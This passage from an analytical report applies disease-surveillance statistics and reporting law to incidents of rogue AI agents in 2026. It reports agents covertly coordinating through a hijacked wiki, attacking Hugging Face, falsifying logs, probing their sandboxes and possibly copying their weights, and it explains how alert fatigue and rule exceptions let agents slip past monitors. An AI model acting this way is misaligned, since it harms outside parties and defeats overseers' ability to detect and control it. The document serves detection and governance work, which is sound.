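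## Counting cases and setting alert thresholds

Raw report counts are a poor basis for an alarm, whether they come from hospitals, sewage plants or server logs. Several reports may describe one event, recent events may not have been detected yet, and a rise may only mean there was more activity to report on. Analysts correct for these problems before judging whether a count is unusually high.

### Duplicate reports

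The OECD runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that software compiles from news articles. It has at least three entries about DseWiki, the German programming wiki that AI agents took over in May 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. That attack also appears separately, for example in *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). A chart of these entries by date would show one takeover in three different years.

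The monitor's schedule explains some of the duplication. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. News about DseWiki came out over several weeks. A language model also writes each entry's details from three articles, which may be how the wrong years got in. The *DSEWiki* page in the crowdsourced AI Incident Database lists a single incident, dated 24 May 2026, with three reports attached.

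Duplicate entries can make a few cases look like a steep trend. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about chatbots' behaviour left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

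One entry can also cover many events. In the AI Incident Database, the same search yielded two harmful instances for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A database of rogue agents would therefore need to store reports, incidents and agents separately, and merge reports that share a victim, an operator and overlapping dates.

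### Delay

The most recent weeks in a surveillance chart usually look too low, because some of their cases have not reached the database yet. Estimating what the final count will be is called nowcasting, and its simplest form is a division:

estimated cases = cases reported so far ÷ share normally reported by this point

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four cases have been reported so far for the latest date. Past data suggest that 40% of cases are reported this quickly, so the estimated total is 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10. The 40% comes from a table with a row for each date on which people fell ill and a column for each length of delay. Analysts use the older rows, which are complete, to estimate the missing entries in newer ones. They then rerun the method on past dates, compare its estimates with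 the final counts, and use the errors to calculate a range for the current estimate.

The six agent incidents of 2026 show how unreliable the correction would be for rogue agents. The public learned within 30 days that agents were behind two of them, the attack on Hugging Face and the fleet on Tencent's cloud. If that one-third share were typical, two publicly known incidents from the past month would imply six in total. But six incidents are far too few to estimate a share from, and the true share may be smaller because the list leaves out incidents nobody has found yet. Johnson and colleagues' method also assumes that delays stay roughly constant over the period used to estimate them, but searchers became much faster in the autumn, which raises the share.

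This correction needs more than an average delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days in media reports about self-driving cars, but the curve fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days. The mean is much higher because a few reports came out years later, while most appeared fairly quickly.

Nowcasting also estimates only the cases that somebody will eventually report, so it misses any agent whose traces disappear before anyone looks.

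### Exposure

The next step turns the number of cases into a rate:

rate = estimated cases ÷ exposure

For self-driving cars, exposure is the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over those four years, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat and the rate fell slightly. They conclude that the incidents are explained by growth in driving rather than growing danger. However, the decline in the rate was small enough to be due to chance, and the mileage data cover only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

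Exposure made a larger difference in Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots. They estimated that US users had 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates depend heavily on figures OpenAI published about its own products, which the researchers extended to every chatbot.

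A poor denominator can also mislead. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by all AI news corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but more articles about AI companies' share prices would also lower the figure, even if AI systems were no safer.

An agent's exposure could be measured in hours of running time, completed tasks or sessions with internet access. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, chose tasks, because a fast model gets through more work in an hour than a slow one. They propose studying agents as a cohort, a defined group that researchers follow over time. Epidemiologists used cohorts to connect smoking with disease. The Nurses' Health Study, for example, asked more than 100,000 nurses about their habits and then recorded who fell ill. Jiang and Colditz treat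 each agent as a participant and the model it runs on as its genes.

In their demonstration, each of 200 agents completed the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600 task runs. The agents ran on nine different models. The researchers told every agent which files a task needed, but did not tell it to open or avoid the others. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened an unneeded file in its task folder, and "probing" when it went outside the folder, for instance by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked.

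Agents probed in 641 tasks, or 18%. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, in about nine tasks each on average. Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had about twice the odds of later probing, with a plausible range from barely any increase to three and a half times the odds. Curiosity became less common as the agents worked through the tasks, but probing did not.

The 18% includes probing as minor as listing the contents of another folder, and the agents worked in an artificial environment, so the figure does not estimate how often agents go rogue. But the total number of tasks is known, including the uneventful ones, and the logs recorded every action. Incident databases contain only the tasks that went wrong, so Jiang and Colditz argue that these databases can't provide rates or valid comparisons.

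### Six phases of an AI incident

Even a corrected rate does not tell officials what to do. During COVID-19, health agencies dealt with unreliable data by classifying the epidemic into broad phases and matching their measures to each one. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for types of AI incident:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, possibly because nobody could have detected one |
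| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then, at a low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use of the technology, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and minor, and controls are working |

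The first two phases might only require watching for new developments, while rapid expansion would justify an immediate investigation. An incident type can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

The researchers first tried to assign phases automatically. Their software corrected counts for delay, exposure and media attention where it had the data, then applied fixed rules to the counts' level and recent slope. They tested it on 75 self-driving car incidents, covered by 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. These incidents made a good test because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days, which provides a much more complete record for comparison.

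The monthly counts in the two records were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months did not raise the correlation much, so slow reporting was not the main cause. The rules put both records in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. These percentages may be inexact, because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months but its dates span 74. After the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions dropped to nearly zero, but the news-based count rose because news outlets covered the suspension.

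Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare phases, using the statistics as one input. A person reading the same news reports can work out why the numbers changed. The researchers identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the points when the overall risk shifted.

The case against the automatic rules is stronger than the case for experts. Nobody gave the reports to an independent panel that had not seen the collision data, and the changes the researchers identified were in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Experts also disagree or delay, and a rule agreed in advance can at least require them to meet.

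Assigning rogue agents to phases would be useful mainly because people would have to say which evidence is missing. Self-sustaining agents are in the first phase. Rogue agents on developers' computers have certainly reached the second, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have reached the third, which depends on whether cases are growing faster than agent use.

Mengesha and colleagues' framework allows for this uncertainty. Analysts start with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For agents, the question could be how many runs with internet access at a given company entered another organisation's computers each quarter. Analysts then estimate trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. They classify the problem as "escalating" if harm per unit is rising and exposure is not falling, "mitigating" if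 exposure is growing but harm per unit is stable or falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is not, and "receding" if harm per unit is falling and exposure is not growing.

A fifth result, "unclassifiable", covers cases where the data cannot support an answer. The results for Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot study were mitigating with a probability of 59%, unclassifiable with 32% and escalating with 10%. Cyberattacks were unclassifiable, because attackers do not declare their activity and victims seldom report failed attempts. Rogue agents would probably also be unclassifiable today to anyone without a developer's usage records.

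### The cumulative sum detector

Expert panels cannot look at every series every day, so surveillance systems use software to decide when a series needs attention. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one week's count is far above normal, but it misses a modest rise that lasts for weeks. The cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, catches such rises by adding up the excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

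Here x(t) is the count in week t and m is the normal average. The allowance k is the amount of excess the detector ignores, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. The "max" keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a quiet month cannot hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when S(t) exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor normally receives 4 suspected cases a week. With k = 1, each week adds its count minus 5 to a running total. The alert threshold is h = 5.

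| Week | Cases | Calculation | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, reset to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, reset to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 + 8 − 5 | 7 (alarm) |

If weekly counts normally vary by about 2 either way, a rule that requires a rise of three times that amount above the usual level would need 10 cases in one week. No week reached 10, so it would not have raised an alarm. With a threshold of 3, CUSUM would have raised its alarm a week earlier, in week 6.

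The average m has to scale with exposure. If a company doubles the hours its agents run, it should expect 8 cases a week instead of 4, and a detector that still used 4 would soon raise an alarm because of growth alone.

Analysts usually choose k from the size of the rise they want to catch. *Surveillance of Community Outbreaks of Respiratory Tract Infections Based on House-Call Visits*, a study from Athens, explains that the cut-off normally lies halfway between the ordinary average and the average during an epidemic. In the example, k = 1 suits a rise from 4 cases to 6. Analysts then set h according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes an animal health system tuned for an expected rate of one false alarm every 52 weeks.

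Raising the threshold h is often a good tradeoff. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, cites the standard result that, under ideal conditions, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. The tradeoff is less favorable in practice. *KAISEN* (2026) used the method to detect when a medical prediction model began treating one group of patients less fairly than another. Doubling the threshold made false alarms about five times rarer, from one every 10 periods to one every 52. But the average delay roughly doubled, so about 1,600 more patients received scores from a faulty model before the alarm, and the detector caught 38 of 48 problems instead of 41.

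Averages like this leave out the problems that a detector never finds. The delays in the six agent incidents have the same limitation, since all six were eventually discovered. A detector can appear faster just by missing the slow, difficult cases, so its delay should always be reported with its sensitivity.

We have no long record of rogue agents from which to calculate m. Health agencies faced the same problem after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, when they needed detectors that could start almost immediately. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, tested three detectors that use only a week of past data. The most sensitive found 82% of simulated outbreaks, about the same as a cumulative sum method that needed five years of data. It also raised false alarms on about 5% of outbreak-free days, compared with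 11% for the cumulative sum method.

Two of the short-history methods leave the two most recent days out of the average, so that the start of an outbreak does not become part of the baseline. For agents, that gap would need to be much longer. Activity on DseWiki lasted about a month, and a detector with a one-week baseline would have begun to treat it as ordinary traffic after the first week.

If false alarms occur on 5% of days, a company would get about 17 a year from one data series and four or five a day from 100 series.

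### Why most alarms are false

The cumulative sum detector looks for changes in a total. A company may instead want to test each agent session and flag the rogue ones. Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of all sessions that are rogue, is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed this for computer security.

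Take a million agent sessions, of which 10 are rogue. A test with 90% sensitivity finds 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Of some 1,009 alarms, 9 are real:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A more sensitive test would hardly help, because even finding all ten rogue sessions would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms from 1,000 to 9, a false positive rate of about one in 111,000.

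Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers recorded 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care when the alarm goes off". He doubted that existing detectors could achieve the lower false positive rate. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

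The same test can work very well on a different population. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents in a hacking evaluation and 1,000 of them go rogue, which is in the range of what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The test would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 49 other agents, so 95% of its alarms would be real. This is a strong argument for monitoring the riskiest runs first, whereas OpenAI did the reverse when it switched off safeguards for its tests.

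### Testing twice

A second test can rescue a weak first one. Suppose that the company applies another test, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, to the 1,009 flagged sessions only:

| | Rogue sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After both tests | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

Analysts now have about 18 sessions to examine instead of 1,009. Adding the second test lowers sensitivity somewhat, and the two tests together find 81% of rogue sessions. The second test can be slow or expensive because it runs on only one session in a thousand. For example, it might check the agent's full instructions and logs after a first test that covered only network traffic.

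These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. If both reacted to the speed of requests, a fast but harmless script would trigger both. Suppose the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions that the first had already flagged. That would produce 200 false alarms alongside the 8 real ones, so only about 4% of alarms would be real. Two tests that use different kinds of evidence are therefore more useful than two versions of the same test.

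Public health officials work this way when they order laboratory tests after an unusual rise in emergency visits. They class each case as suspected, probable or confirmed to record how far it has moved through this process. Another approach is to delay the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless.

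### Too many alarms, and too few

Security teams face the base-rate problem every day. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 27% were failed intrusion attempts. The largest group, 49%, correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation.

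People who see this many harmless alerts begin to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to draw on, but studies of power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Teams also reduce the number of alerts by writing exceptions into their rules for activity they know is harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker or AI agent whose behaviour fits an old exception can then go unnoticed.

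Hacking evaluations are especially likely to produce alerts with an innocent explanation, because the agents are supposed to scan and attack systems. The OpenAI responders who let an evaluation continue after the scanning alert of 27 June had found such an explanation. These explanations usually turn out to be right, and there is no evidence that the responders were tired of alerts.

Some researchers would still accept the extra alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which deals with attackers who misuse a computer's own tools, argues that it is better to have analysts sift through false positives than to risk missing an attack. That requires enough analysts. If the million sessions all came from one day and each of the 1,009 alarms took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 21 people checking alarms full-time.

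An alarm can also cause trouble when it is correct. On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that a new H1N1 influenza had become a pandemic. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* explains that the definition depended on spread between continents, not on severity. The WHO thought the illness was about as severe as seasonal influenza, although it seemed to affect healthy young people more. The WHO also worried that the virus might become deadlier.

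After governments bought vaccines for a pandemic that seemed mild, critics accused the WHO of overreacting. According to *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns*, they pointed to drug companies' commercial interests and claimed that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic. Laboratories had confirmed only about 16,000 deaths worldwide by February 2010, compared with the millions estimated for earlier pandemics. But *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* argues that these figures are not comparable, because researchers had estimated the earlier tolls from the rise in deaths from all causes, which includes many people who were never tested.

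An independent committee reviewed the response for more than a year and found shortcomings at the WHO but no evidence of misconduct, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. *Incidence, Severity and Impact of Influenza* reports that the WHO was then tasked with developing a consistent way to assess severity.

The declaration was accurate as a measurement of spread. The dispute arose because governments had tied expensive measures to it, and the public took it as a statement about danger. An alert about rogue agents could go wrong in the same way. "Agents have reached 14 websites" describes spread, but most of the finds behind that figure in September 2026 were a handful of posts.

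Critics made the opposite complaint about COVID-19, that the WHO acted too late. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak met the formal test for an international emergency, and the WHO did not declare one until 30 January. Tsang and colleagues estimated a corrected doubling time of about nine days for Wuhan, and at that rate an outbreak grows by about 70% in a week. A threshold based on confirmed cases was bound to be crossed late, because the early case definitions missed most infections.

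### Setting the threshold from the costs

The influenza and COVID-19 disputes were partly about which mistake is worse. A simple rule from decision theory makes the comparison explicit. If F is the cost of responding to a false alarm and L is the loss that a response to a true one would prevent, responding is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds

F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed rogue agent causes $500,000 of damage. Having an analyst review a session costs $500, so a review is worthwhile when the chance that an alarm is true exceeds 0.1%. Stopping an evaluation costs $50,000, so that chance must exceed about 9%. In the earlier example, 0.9% of the first test's alarms are true, which justifies a review but not stopping the evaluation. Of the alarms that also pass the second test, 45% are true, which is enough to justify stopping it.

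One detector can therefore have several thresholds. A weak signal might be enough to preserve the logs, a stronger one to call in an analyst, and an even stronger one to shut down a run. This also avoids the worst feature of the 2009 declaration, in which one announcement triggered every response at once.

The costs are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Abraham and colleagues leave cost-based triggers for future work, and *KAISEN* says only that users should weigh the clinical harm from delay against the burden of reviewing false alarms. False alarms also do more harm as they multiply, because each one makes staff less likely to take the next seriously. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* measures delay and the number of false alarms, and also counts the patient cases in those alarms as a practical measure of the burden, since someone would have to review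 those cases.

For an agent that might copy itself, L grows with every day of delay, so the threshold should be lower than for an agent that its developer can switch off at any time. The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed agent may also fall on different people. A developer that stops an evaluation bears the loss from the interruption, while much of the damage from a missed agent falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face or a volunteer who runs a wiki. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

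## Legal duties to report and their deadlines

Without a reporting law, an AI developer decides for itself which alarms are serious and whom to tell. Reporting laws remove some of that choice by specifying which events must be reported, by when and to which authority. Doctors have had such duties since the nineteenth century, and many companies must now report cyberattacks. California's SB 53, the first US state law of this kind for the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026.

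### Who reports a disease

A notifiable disease is one that doctors, laboratories or both must report to a health authority. In the United States each state has its own list, and reports go to a local or state health department. States then voluntarily report cases to CDC, on a schedule that depends on the disease. A state should phone CDC within four hours about smallpox and notify it within 24 hours about measles, but can include Lyme disease in its next routine transmission.

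English law requires doctors to report a notifiable disease when they reasonably suspect it, before it is confirmed. They must inform the local authority within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent. A laboratory that identifies a listed organism reports separately to the national health agency, normally within seven days, so a case can still be reported if the doctor forgets.

Doctors often forget to report cases. In a 2002 review of US studies, Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose found that the share of cases reported ranged from 9% to 99%. The average was 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections, which often have dedicated staff and funding, and 49% for other diseases. Reporting depends on effort as much as on the legal duty. Effler and colleagues found that automatic reporting from laboratory computers, which Hawaii tested in the late 1990s, produced 2.3 times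 as many reports as the existing system and delivered them almost four days earlier on average.

Doctors and laboratories also report cases they did not cause, so a doctor who reports measles admits no fault and risks no lawsuit from the patient's contacts. An AI developer that reports its own agent may be admitting fault and risking lawsuits, like a restaurant that reports poisoning its customers.

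### Staged reports after a cyberattack

Cyber rules usually require the victim to report an attack. The victim may be embarrassed or liable for poor security, but it did not carry out the attack. The table compares three of these rules.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
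| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | The organisation reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| US securities rule | A listed company decides that the incident is material to investors | Four business days |

NIS2 requires more detail at each stage. The early warning has to state little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces that could help others spot the attacker. The final report explains the likely root cause. An authority can therefore warn others on the first day without waiting for an explanation that may take weeks, and an organisation has not broken the law if it later corrects its first account.

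EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many missed that date. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duty begins only when a final rule takes effect. The responsible agency, CISA, proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

The securities rule, by contrast, is meant to inform investors. Its reports are public and can move a share price, so a company first decides whether the incident matters to investors. The company must not delay that decision unreasonably, but the four-day deadline starts only once the decision is made. If deciding takes weeks, the report can arrive later than one due 15 days after discovery. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) explains that the rule covers only public companies. Anthropic filed for its initial public offering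 only in October 2026.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so a 24-hour deadline would have saved only days out of a delay of more than two months. In the Australian Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in September, so a 72-hour deadline could have saved weeks.

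A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep their logs.

### The AI rules

The table lists the main AI rules and proposals as of early December 2026. Only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act currently impose a legal duty to report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
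|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A "critical safety incident", which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
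| AI Act, EU | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Code of practice, EU (voluntary) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | None of its own |
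| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | None set in law |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Loss of control over an agent, and near misses | None binding | The three agencies | None |
| Australian recommendation, November 2026 | Would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | "Time-bound", length undecided | Australian government | Undecided |

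California's reporting trigger is narrow. State Assembly staff summarise the catastrophic risks behind it as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California and New York share. An Illinois law with a 72-hour deadline, also due to take effect in 2027, uses the same definition.

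Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines in days come from the code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI has signed it. News reports sometimes attribute these deadlines to the act itself, as Nolan does in giving 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. The code also requires updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

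The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in the autumn of 2026. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and at its first formal meeting it asked a defence official to design a process for doing so. The headline of Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, suggests that the group had a 120-day deadline for its own work. Fischer and Presta wrote six weeks later that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts, so the demand depended on political pressure.

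The day after that meeting, the standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published practices for agents in training and evaluation. Hoefer explains that under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an outside attacker directed the agent. A near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

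This definition is close to that of a rogue agent and much wider than California's. Following it is voluntary, but California Legislature records show that the state may accept federal rules or guidance in place of its own reporting requirements if the federal ones are at least as strict. Federal agencies could therefore have some influence on state reporting without a new act of Congress.

Australia's proposal followed a review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Under the recommendation on reporting, the government need only "consider" a mandatory duty, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised a regulator with significant penalties.

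### Why California and the EU treated Hugging Face differently

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
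2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The attack doesn't fit the first three kinds of incident because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is harder to rule out, since some of the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes evaluations only for this fourth kind, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deception, although Mission Local describes the law more broadly as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the exclusion is a poor reason for not reporting. A better reason is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk.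 California's conclusion is reasonable, but an official could have disagreed if they thought that 700 agents jointly attacking a company met this requirement.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would have made no difference, because it applies only to events that meet the definition. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Developers could still have argued about how much the risk had increased, but the duty to report would not have depended on an injury.

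The EU definition includes incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm to property, but it is not obvious that a break-in at one company qualifies. Fischer and Presta think the act's wording arguably excludes it. They add that the European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives its signatories five days to report them.

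Lawyers disagree about whether the incident had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably fell outside the duty, because Article 2(8) of the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model mainly drove the attack, which supports Küsters's reading. But the same article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on another company's live servers. The drafters probably wrote that exception for planned trials, not an escape, so a court could decide either way.

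OpenAI's report does not settle the question, because a company can file one as a precaution. OpenAI's other reporting choices are hard to explain by a single rule. In mid-September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the takeover of the German wiki, but another Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the case became public.

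The AI Office could not yet fine anyone when the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

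The difference in wording could matter even more for a self-sustaining agent. If a model copied its weights to hijacked computers and ran there without hurting anyone, California's first and third tests would not apply. The developer might have to report the copying only if it involved deception and showed increased catastrophic risk. By contrast, the EU code expressly lists a model's removal of its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

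### Reporting near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and make agents easier to trace to their operators. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and regulators would check that companies had fixed the causes.

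The weeks before the Hugging Face attack illustrate what a wider reporting trigger might have done. If the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July had counted as a reportable near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in began, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

The wiki might have given an earlier warning. If OpenAI knew about the swarm by 21 June, as visits from its addresses suggest, even a 15-day report would have been due on 6 July. An official who received both reports might have noticed that agents in separate tests were exchanging messages through systems they were not supposed to write to. But it is far from certain that a new office would have understood the connection, or could have persuaded OpenAI to pause its tests, in the few days left.

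*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a mandatory system for deployed AI, modeled partly on those in nuclear power and aviation. Such a system would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were in an internal evaluation.

A reporting duty that falls only on developers misses some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download may never see what happens to it, and recommends reporting across the whole supply chain. Cloud companies and website hosts could then report agents they did not build, much as laboratories report cases of disease. SB 53 already allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but the RubyGems staff did not know that the flood of packages came from AI agents, and they could not have judged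 whether it met the legal definition.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Too many reports, legal risk and hasty conclusions

A broad definition of a reportable incident could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Agents get around restrictions often enough in tests that reporting each attempt separately would recreate the false alarm problem inside a government office. Legal protection would make this worse by making reporting safer and therefore more common.

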